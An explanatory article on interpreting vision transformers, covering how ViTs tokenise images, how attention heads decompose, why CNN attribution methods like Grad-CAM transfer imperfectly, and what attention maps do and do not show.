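# Interpreting Vision Transformers: Attention Maps, Token Artifacts and the Decomposition of Attention Heads

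## How does a vision transformer turn an image into an answer?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. Each patch becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates all the vectors together until one of them can represent the whole image. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the first transformer, which was designed for machine translation and used vectors to represent pieces of words. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) fed image patches to almost the same network.

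Convolutional networks dominated image recognition at that time. They slide small filters over the picture, so each layer mixes only neighbouring positions. In a ViT, any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on, but this freedom means that ViTs need more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet alone (1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes), the models were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 303 million training images, their largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet and matched the best convolutional networks of the day.

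Someone trying to explain such a model may want to know which regions of the image matter to the answer, what information a particular token (one of the vectors) stores, or what a particular component of the network contributes. Answering one of these questions well may still leave the other two unanswered.

### From pixels to tokens

The model ViT-Base/16 cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The 16 in its name is the side of a patch in pixels, so each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies each patch's values by a learned matrix $E$ to get a token of $D$ numbers. $D$ also happens to be 768 in ViT-Base, but it is 1,024 in ViT-Large.

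The model adds one more token to the sequence, called [CLS] (short for "class"), which brings the total to 197. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and its final state represents the whole image. Some newer models also insert register tokens, blank extra inputs that Darcet, Oquab and colleagues proposed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) to give the model room for internal computation.

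Attention on its own ignores order, so the model adds to each token a learned position embedding, a vector specific to that place in the sequence:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x_1E;\ x_2E;\ \dots;\ x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

At the start of training, these position vectors carry no information about rows and columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches have similar position vectors, as do patches in the same row or column.

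### What one layer does

ViT-Base passes the tokens through 12 layers of identical design, each with its own weights. A layer consists of an attention block and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is two linear maps with a non-linear function between them:

$$z'_\ell = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

The MLP works on each token separately. Only attention moves information between tokens.

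LN stands for layer normalisation, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, devised to make training faster and more stable. For one token $x$, the model computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the token's own entries, then rescales:

$$\text{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

with a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$. Leave out the gain and bias, and the vector (1, 2, 3) becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22). So does (10, 20, 30). An attention block or an MLP therefore receives no information about how long a token's vector is overall. The original transformer of Vaswani and colleagues normalised the running total after every block, whereas a ViT normalises only the copy that enters the block. The total itself keeps its length, and can grow.

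### Attention, with numbers

Inside an attention head, three learned matrices turn every normalised token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each with $D_h$ entries. Stack these as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the head computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the new information for token $i$, and it depends on the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key. The softmax exponentiates the scores in a row and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{D_h}$ because they suspected that large scores in wide heads push the softmax into a range where training hardly progresses. They noted that if the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with variance 1, their dot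 product has variance $D_h$, which the division brings back to 1.

A toy head with $D_h = 4$ and three tokens computes the update for [CLS], whose query is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.09, 0, 0, 0) |
| Patch A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.67, 0, 0) |
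| Patch B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0.73, 0) |

The head's output for [CLS] is the sum of the last column, (0.09, 0.67, 0.73, 0). Patch A has by far the largest weight, but patch B adds a slightly larger vector to the output because its value vector is three times as long. In a real model, the [CLS] row of $A$ has 196 patch weights, and laying them out on the 14 × 14 grid produces an attention map.

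### Why the heads add up

ViT-Base runs 12 heads side by side in every layer, each with 64 dimensions. A single head can produce only one weighted average per token; several heads can draw on different places and different kinds of information at once. The standard description joins the 12 outputs $r_1, \dots, r_{12}$ end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, which makes the heads look entangled. They are not. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut the output matrix into one block per head and got

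$$[r_1, r_2, \dots, r_{12}]\,W_O = r_1W_O^{1} + r_2W_O^{2} + \dots + r_{12}W_O^{12}$$

Each head thus has its own output matrix and adds its own vector. Because $r_h$ is a weighted sum over tokens, the layer's output also splits by token. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this to break an image representation into contributions from heads and patches.

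Each block adds its output to what was there before, and Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. In ViT-Base, the final state of the [CLS] token is the sum of its starting vector, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Splitting the attention outputs by head gives a sum of 157 terms. A component's direct effect is the term it adds to this sum.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note about language models whose argument applies equally to ViTs, explains that the sum is exact once all the terms are known, but the terms depend on one another. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 5 changes the inputs of all later layers. Their MLPs and normalisations respond non-linearly, so the final state does not simply shift by $v$. A head with a tiny direct effect may therefore still have a large effect through later layers.

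### Where the answer comes from, and how the models learn

After the last layer, the model normalises the [CLS] token's vector once more. In a plain classifier, a final learned map turns this vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Other models use the vector differently, depending on their training.

Supervised ViTs learn from class labels that people assigned to images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs this way, and so did Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) in *DeiT III*. They kept the plain architecture but improved the training recipe, for instance by randomly turning each training image grey, blurring it or inverting its bright tones. Their ViT-Huge reached 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet with no other training data.

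OpenAI's CLIP learns from captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together to output vectors in one shared space. For each batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs.

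A model with this training can classify images into categories for which it never had labelled examples, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a heron.", and encodes it as a text vector $c_j$ of length 1. With the image vector $\phi(x)$ scaled to the same length, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_j\ \phi(x)^\top c_j$$

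To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, capped at 100, and applies a softmax. At the cap, similarities of 0.27 for "heron" and 0.25 for "crane" become probabilities of 88% and 12%, so small differences in angle can change the probabilities a lot. The wording of the text also affects accuracy. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane, and the bare name doesn't distinguish them. Using the template "A photo of a …" instead of bare names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples.

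OpenAI kept CLIP's training data private. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction with the same training objective. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used it in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* to train models on up to two billion public image-text pairs from LAION. Their ViT-L/14 scored 75.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model of the same size and image resolution, and their larger ViT-H/14 scored 78.0%. Much of the research on CLIP's internals uses these open models.

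DINO uses no labels or captions. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) gave different crops of an image to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output and set the teacher's weights to a slow-moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only large crops while the student also receives small ones, so the student has to match the teacher's output for most of the image using only a small part of it.

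Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) scaled this up in *DINOv2*. They assembled 142 million curated images, trained a ViT with 1.1 billion parameters on them, and distilled it into smaller models trained to imitate it. They also added a second objective, which hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those positions. This matters for interpretation because in the other families here the training objective acts only on the output of [CLS], so nothing directly rewards a patch token for still describing its own patch at the end.

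### Instruments of evidence

A linear probe tests what information a token stores. The researcher freezes the model, collects the token's vectors for many images and trains a linear classifier to predict some property from them. High accuracy on new images means that the vectors encode the property in a form a linear classifier can read. Darcet and colleagues probed individual tokens of the largest DINOv2 model. A classifier on [CLS] identified the ImageNet class 86.0% of the time, compared with 65.8% for a classifier on one ordinary patch token. They also trained probes to recover a patch's position and its pixels. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. The accuracy figures are also approximate, since Caron and colleagues saw large swings when they changed the classifier's learning rate.

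Researchers often measure what a component contributes by mean-ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over many images. This removes the information specific to each image but keeps the constant part. Replacing the output with zero would remove both, and might disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the image. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct effects of all MLPs at once in three OpenCLIP models. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. So the MLPs write little image-specific information directly into the output. They may still be indispensable, because later layers continued to receive the MLPs' true outputs in this experiment.

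The deletion test checks claims about which regions of an image affect the model's output. An explanation method ranks the patches by importance, and the researcher masks them in order, starting with the most important, and records the model's score for the class after each step. Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and masking the 20 top-ranked patches of 196 lowers it to 0.3, while masking 20 random patches lowers it only to 0.8. The ranking has then identified patches that the output depends on. The area under the curve of scores summarizes the result in one number, and lower is better. Critics object that a photograph with grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data, so part of any drop may come from the unfamiliar input. With a ViT, the researcher can partly avoid this problem by leaving the tokens out of the sequence instead of masking the patches, though an incomplete sequence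 can also be unfamiliar to the model.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of representations, say those of two layers or two models. Put the vectors for the same $n$ inputs into the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then list how similar each input is to every other within each set. After centring, which removes the average and gives $\bar K$ and $\bar L$, the formula in *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting during fine-tuning, is

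$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

The top line multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides out the overall size of each matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each representation is a single number per input, CKA is the squared correlation. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that rotating one set of vectors or stretching all of them by the same factor does not change the score. CKA can therefore compare models whose individual dimensions have no common meaning.

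A low CKA score can be misleading because CKA can understate the similarity between layers of different types. In such cases, *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) relies only on how the score varies, not on its level. A few very long vectors can also dominate the result, because the entries of $K$ grow with the length of the vectors.

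## Why do methods built for convolutional networks not carry over unchanged?

When ViTs appeared in 2020, researchers already had good tools for explaining convolutional neural networks (CNNs). These tools work because positions inside a CNN correspond to places in the image and single channels often respond to something a person can name. The architecture of a ViT guarantees neither property, although training often produces something close to both.

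### How the CNN tools work

Each value in a CNN layer depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. With 3 × 3 filters, this region is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second, and 7 × 7 in the third. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations with the same layout as the image, so a high value near the top left of the grid means that something near the top left of the image matched the filter.

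Grad-CAM combines these grids into a heatmap for one class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the last convolutional layer, because they expected its channels to respond to things like object parts while still keeping their positions. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ before the softmax, then

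$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how strongly the class score responds to channel $k$, averaged over positions. Suppose a channel for dog ears has weight 0.5 and a channel for grass has weight −0.2. A position with activations of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position with activations of 0 and 5 gets −1, which becomes 0 because the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

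In some CNNs this is more than a rule of thumb. If the network averages each channel over the grid and then takes a weighted sum with weights $w_k^c$, the order of the sums can change:

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The inner sum on the right is the contribution of position $(i,j)$, so the score splits exactly into contributions from each position. Grad-CAM recovers these contributions up to a constant factor, except the negative ones, which the ReLU removes. In other networks, Grad-CAM is a linear approximation.

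Feature visualisation generates a picture that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the activation of one neuron, or of a whole channel across all positions. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that resembles no photograph. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. The resulting pictures often make sense, but not always. One neuron, for example, responded to cats, foxes and cars.

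In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) checked channels against labelled images instead. Their dataset marks objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they kept the strongest 0.5% of activations, enlarged the grid to the size of the image, and compared the active area with the area of each concept. They counted the channel as a detector for a concept if the overlap of the two areas divided by their union exceeded 0.04.

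One experiment tested whether individual channels were special by rotating the 256 channels of a late layer in AlexNet, an early CNN, so that every new channel was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information but had 80% fewer distinct detectors.

### What a ViT changes

Attention can mix information from the whole image from the first layer on, so the architecture does not force token 57 in layer 8 to describe patch 57. Skip connections make it more likely to do so, because they carry each token's earlier vector forward in the residual stream.

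The [CLS] token causes a more immediate problem for Grad-CAM. If a classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, the derivative of the score with respect to the final patch tokens is zero, so the map is blank. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the usual workaround of applying Grad-CAM to the tokens entering the last block. The resulting map shows only what [CLS] takes from the patches in that block. Anything [CLS] collected in the eleven earlier layers of a ViT-Base is already in its own vector, which the map leaves out.

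*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) tests the same method on a CNN and a vision transformer. The method rewrites a network's activations as a combination of named concepts, such as "pointy ears", then deletes the most important ones to see whether the prediction suffers. The deletion score, where higher means more damage, was 0.90 on ResNet-34, a standard CNN. It was 0.02 on the patch tokens of ViT-B/16, although the same concepts reconstructed the tokens well enough to preserve 98% of predictions. Akash and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly, because they left [CLS] untouched and it already carried information from earlier layers. The ViT's concept maps were also worse. For example, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline.

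### Does a token still describe its own patch?

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, made the first detailed comparison. They studied four ViTs, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, and two ResNets, mostly trained on JFT-300M, Google's set of about 300 million images. Using CKA, they found that a ViT's early and late layers resemble each other much more than a ResNet's do. About the lowest half of the ResNet's layers matched only the lowest quarter of the ViT's.

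They then measured how far each attention head reaches by averaging the distance from a patch to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads were global. The outputs of the local heads were the most similar to those of early ResNet layers, and the similarity fell steadily as the heads' reach increased.

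Skip connections were very influential in the ViT. Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector arriving through the skip connection by the length of what the block adds, and this ratio was much higher in the ViT than in the ResNet. For [CLS], the ratio was high in the first half of the network and lower in the second, while patch tokens showed the reverse. When they trained ViTs without skip connections in one block, the layers before and after that block no longer resembled each other. Removing them from a middle block lowered performance by 4%.

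Tokens retained information about their location despite this mixing. In the final block, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own input patches, and this similarity was more sharply localised than in a ResNet. Tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. Localisation was much weaker in a ViT trained to classify from the average of its tokens, without [CLS], so the way a model classifies affects what its patch tokens store.

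Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, agreed about most of the network but not about the last layer. In the middle of a ViT-B/16, they found that the activations of single features outlined regions of the image. One feature was active on nearly all the gravel in a photograph and inactive on the lizard sitting there. In the last layer, the activations were nearly uniform. They then took the classifier trained on [CLS] and applied it, without retraining, to each final patch token:

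| What the classifier received | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| [CLS], normal model | 84.20% |
| A single patch token, average over positions | 75.75% |
| A single patch token, best position | 80.16% |
| [CLS], kept apart from the patches until the last layer | 78.61% |

For the last row, Ghiasi and colleagues let the patches exchange information only among themselves for eleven layers, then inserted a [CLS] vector that was the same for every image. The model still classified most images correctly, so one layer is enough for [CLS] to gather most of what it needs. They concluded that the last layer works like a learned average pooling. Together with the deletion experiment of Akash and colleagues, this suggests that the information is redundant, because [CLS] has much of it before the last block and the patches can supply most of it again.

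The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because CKA and a classifier test different things. A token can contain the class of the whole image and still resemble its own patch more than any other. Some disagreement remains, because when Raghu and colleagues trained classifiers on single patch tokens, using ten images per class, those trained on tokens from a ViT with [CLS] did poorly even in high layers. They used ViT-B/32, so the extent of mixing in the last layer may depend on the model and its training. A heatmap made from last-layer tokens therefore needs to be checked on the particular model.

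Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not learn local attention in their early layers, which they attributed to a lack of data. But Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, got local attention from just 50,000 small images by using CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. They measured attention distance on a scale where 0 means that patches attend only to themselves and 1 is the diagonal of the image. The most local head scored at most 0.024 in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it. Their model had only 2.4 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large models.

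The CKA results also need careful interpretation. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) points out that two layers can have high CKA and still encode different features, and that skip connections may account for part of the similarity within a ViT. The skip-removal experiment supports the second point.

Darcet and colleagues found that very large DINOv2 models store information about the whole image in some patches with redundant content, as *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) recounts. So even a ViT whose tokens are mostly local can have some that are not, and these may have extreme activations. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, a 2026 comparison of CNNs, ViTs and human perception, had to clip the activations of CLIP and DINOv2 before analysing them, but not those of VGG-19, the CNN in the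 study.

### Do single channels still mean something?

Ghiasi and colleagues also tried feature visualisation on 38 transformer models. It failed on queries, keys and values, producing mostly high-frequency patterns, but worked on the hidden layer of the MLPs, which in ViT-B/16 has 3,072 entries per token instead of 768. The images progressed from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones, much as in a CNN. Some features in CLIP models were more abstract, such as one that responded to skulls, tombstones, bloody weapons and zombies.

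Ghiasi and colleagues think that 768 entries are too few to give each concept its own, so several concepts share an entry. Another possible reason is that a single entry of a query has no special status. If you rotate all the queries and keys of a head by the same matrix, every dot product stays the same, and so does the attention. The hidden units of an MLP do have a special status, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

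Even there, single units may not be the best choice. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares raw neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Raters who did not know which was which found the autoencoder features clearly more interpretable at every layer.

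### Which attribution methods transfer?

Attribution methods, such as Grad-CAM, score parts of an image by their importance to an output. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 of them on eight publicly available models in August 2026. The models were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six later designs:

- Swin-B, with attention inside shifting windows
- PVT-v2-B2, which shrinks the grid of keys and values
- MaxViT-S, which combines local blocks with a sparse grid across the image
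- MobileViT-v2, a mixture of convolution and attention
- EfficientViT-B1 and B2, which replace softmax attention with a cheaper linear form

All models received the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, and each method explained the model's predicted class. Two of the 13 methods, attention rollout and AttnLRP (a form of relevance propagation), use attention directly and ran only on ViT-B/16.

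The other 11 ran on every model. Saliency takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Input×Gradient multiplies this gradient by the pixel value, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes its variance over such copies. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP accumulate gradients between a baseline image and the real one. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights. Occlusion, RISE and LIME treat the model as a black box and measure how the output changes when they hide parts of the image.

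The table gives the results for the CNN and the plain ViT. "Peak in box" is the share of images where the map's highest point falls inside the object's bounding box. A random point falls inside it 61% of the time. "Energy on object" is the share of the map inside the object's exact outline, with a random baseline of 0.18. "Sensitivity" measures how much the map changes when the image is altered slightly, so lower is better.

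| Method | Peak in box: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Energy on object: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity: ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 3.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | – | – | 0.96 | 1.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
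| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 16.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 17.18 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | – | – | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | – | – | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | – | – | 1.31 | 1.68 |

Grad-CAM transfers best to the plain ViT in terms of location, at least with the workaround for [CLS]. It is also much faster than Occlusion, taking about 27 milliseconds per image instead of 11 seconds. Occlusion's peak score fell too, even though the method makes no assumptions about the network's internals, so part of the drop may come from a difference in what the models use rather than from a failure of the methods.

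On the linear-attention model EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's peak score was only 0.55 and its energy score 0.27. When the methods were ranked by peak-in-box score, the average rank correlation between pairs of the eight models was 0.35 (1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation), and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. A method's rank on a CNN is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on another architecture.

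Grad-CAM++ has the most instructive failure. It assumes a score that is linear in the averaged channels, and from this derives a weight for each position:

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

Nishankar and colleagues argue that when a softmax connects all tokens, the terms in the denominator of the Grad-CAM++ weights can cancel. Dividing by a number close to zero turns small errors into huge weights. On Swin-B, where attention stays inside windows, Grad-CAM++ was almost as stable as Grad-CAM (0.206 against 0.204). This fits their explanation, though they did not measure the denominator. In a rerun on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a median sensitivity of only 2.0 but a worst case of 523. A few images therefore dominate the average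 in the table.

The peak-in-box measure is also too lenient. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B even though only 51% of its energy was on the object. A map that covers the object may still be unfaithful, because the model may have used the background. Ghiasi and colleagues had already found that ViT-B/16 kept 32% top-5 accuracy when they masked out the object's bounding box, compared with 19% for ResNet-50.

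The benchmark's tests of faithfulness were mostly inconclusive. One test correlates the attribution scores with the change in output when researchers alter random sets of pixels. The average correlations all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). A second measure gave some methods positive scores on one model and negative scores on another. The study includes only one plain ViT and no DINOv2 model, and its models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences.

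### What a ViT offers instead

A CNN applies the same filter weights to every image, whereas a ViT computes new attention weights for each image. Researchers can read the attention weights directly from the matrix $A$, without gradients or approximations.

The split by head and token is also finer than the split by place in a CNN with average pooling. Over all layers $\ell$, heads $h$ and tokens $j$ of ViT-Base, and leaving aside constant bias terms, attention adds this to [CLS] before the final normalisation:

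$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}\sum_{j} A^{\ell h}_{\text{CLS},j}\; v_j^{\ell h}\, W_O^{\ell h}$$

But the value $v_j^{\ell h}$ is computed from the token at layer $\ell$, after earlier layers have mixed information between tokens. A large term for token 57 means that [CLS] received a lot from that token, but what it received may not be information about patch 57.

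## What does an attention map show, and what does it leave out?

An attention map is the [CLS] row of one head's attention matrix, without [CLS]'s weight on itself, laid out on the patch grid. It shows which tokens [CLS] attended to in that head and layer. It does not by itself establish what the model based its answer on, though people often read it that way.

### Making a map

Most published maps come from the last layer. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) averages that layer's [CLS] weights over all heads, while *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) defines a separate map for each head. For models without a [CLS] token, such as Swin, the first paper averages over all querying tokens instead, so the map shows how much attention each patch receives from the others.

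Plotting software usually stretches the colours to fill the available range, which hides how much attention the patches receive in total. If [CLS] attends to itself with a weight of 0.7, the patches share only 0.3, but the picture looks the same as if they had shared the full weight of 1.

Caron and colleagues made these maps popular with DINO. Although the model was trained without labels, heads in its last layer outlined objects. Different heads picked out different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. The maps were also unusually detailed, because dividing 480-pixel images into 8-pixel patches gives a 60 × 60 grid.

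Caron and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the patches that held 60% of the attention in each model's best head and comparing them with hand-drawn object outlines from the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. The score was the area of overlap divided by the area of union. DINO's ViT-S/16 scored 45.9%, a supervised model of the same design 27.3%, and a random baseline 22.0%. But the supervised model classified ImageNet images more accurately, at 79.8% against 77.0% for a linear classifier on DINO's features, so a model can evidently recognise an object that its attention map fails to outline.

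*Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the measurement at every layer and for more training methods. Three other self-supervised methods produced maps about as good as DINO's, among them the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. Supervised and CLIP models did much worse in late layers, but were closer to the self-supervised models in early and middle layers. Showing the last layer, as is usually done, therefore favors the self-supervised models.

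### Weight is not contribution

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector, and the map shows only the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value, meaning the value vector after the head's output matrix. They proposed measuring the length of the whole term, $\lVert\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$.

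Suppose patch A has an attention weight of 0.6 and a transformed value of length 0.5, while patch B has a weight of 0.2 and a transformed value of length 4. A contributes a vector of length 0.3 and B one of length 0.8. The map shows A three times as bright as B, although B contributes more than twice as much.

Length alone can also mislead, because a vector's effect on the score depends on its direction too. Suppose the score for "heron" rises along one direction, ignoring the final normalisation. If A's vector points in that direction, it adds 0.3 to the score. B's vector adds nothing if it is at right angles to that direction, and at an angle of 120° it lowers the score by 0.4.

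Kobayashi and colleagues tried their measure on BERT, a language model with 144 heads. BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet earlier work had found that changing this attention hardly affects the model's predictions. The norms explain why, because separators that received large attention weights tended to have short vectors $f(x)$, so the product stayed small. The rank correlation between attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for separators and only −0.06 for ordinary words.

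The correction changes the attention map more when the length of $f(x)$ varies more within a head. That length typically varied by about 22% around its average, far less than in the example above, but in one head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, raised the same problem in ViTs, where background patches with high attention can turn into short vectors. They multiplied each attention weight by the change in the length of the token's vector and by a factor for how closely the vector's new direction matches its old one. Because the second factor compares the vector only with its earlier version, it doesn't measure whether the vector favours a particular class.

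*Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) uses Kobayashi and colleagues' measure and sums the vector lengths over heads, which ignores that vectors from different heads may cancel. *TraceCLIP* (2026) keeps the full vector that each patch adds to [CLS] and maps it into CLIP's shared space, where a researcher can compare it with text.

An attention weight may also have little to do with a patch's content. *Bifocal* (2026) explains how this happens even though layer normalisation equalises vector lengths. A few channels dominate a very long vector, and they still dominate after normalisation, so long vectors point in a similar direction. If the [CLS] query responds to that direction, all patches with such vectors get higher scores, and the softmax turns the increase into a multiplier. This is one cause of attention artifacts, which are patches that draw very large attention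 although their content does not warrant it.

### Heads, layers and classes

Averaging over heads loses information as well. Suppose one head of twelve gives patch P a weight of 0.60 and the others give it 0.005 each, while all twelve give patch Q 0.06. The averages are 0.055 for P and 0.060 for Q, so Q looks slightly more important even though no head concentrates on it. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, warn that such averaging blurs important patterns. Two heads that give a patch the same weight can also contribute differently, because each head has its own value and output matrices.

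An attention map also assigns each token's weight to its original patch, even though earlier layers have mixed in information from other patches. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) shows the same problem in a feature map that scores a supervised ViT-B/16's patches by how closely their tokens match [CLS]. Background patches dominated the highest scores. Masking the top-scoring patches in the input image, even more than half of all patches, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. The paper attributes this to information about the object spreading into background tokens, which gave them high scores although the model did not need their pixels.

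The map also leaves out the skip connection, which carries forward everything added to [CLS] in earlier layers. If the last block adds little to that, even a perfect account of the block would explain little of the model's output. This is a serious problem in some large models. In models with registers, part of what the block adds comes from the registers, which the map doesn't show because they have no position in the image grid.

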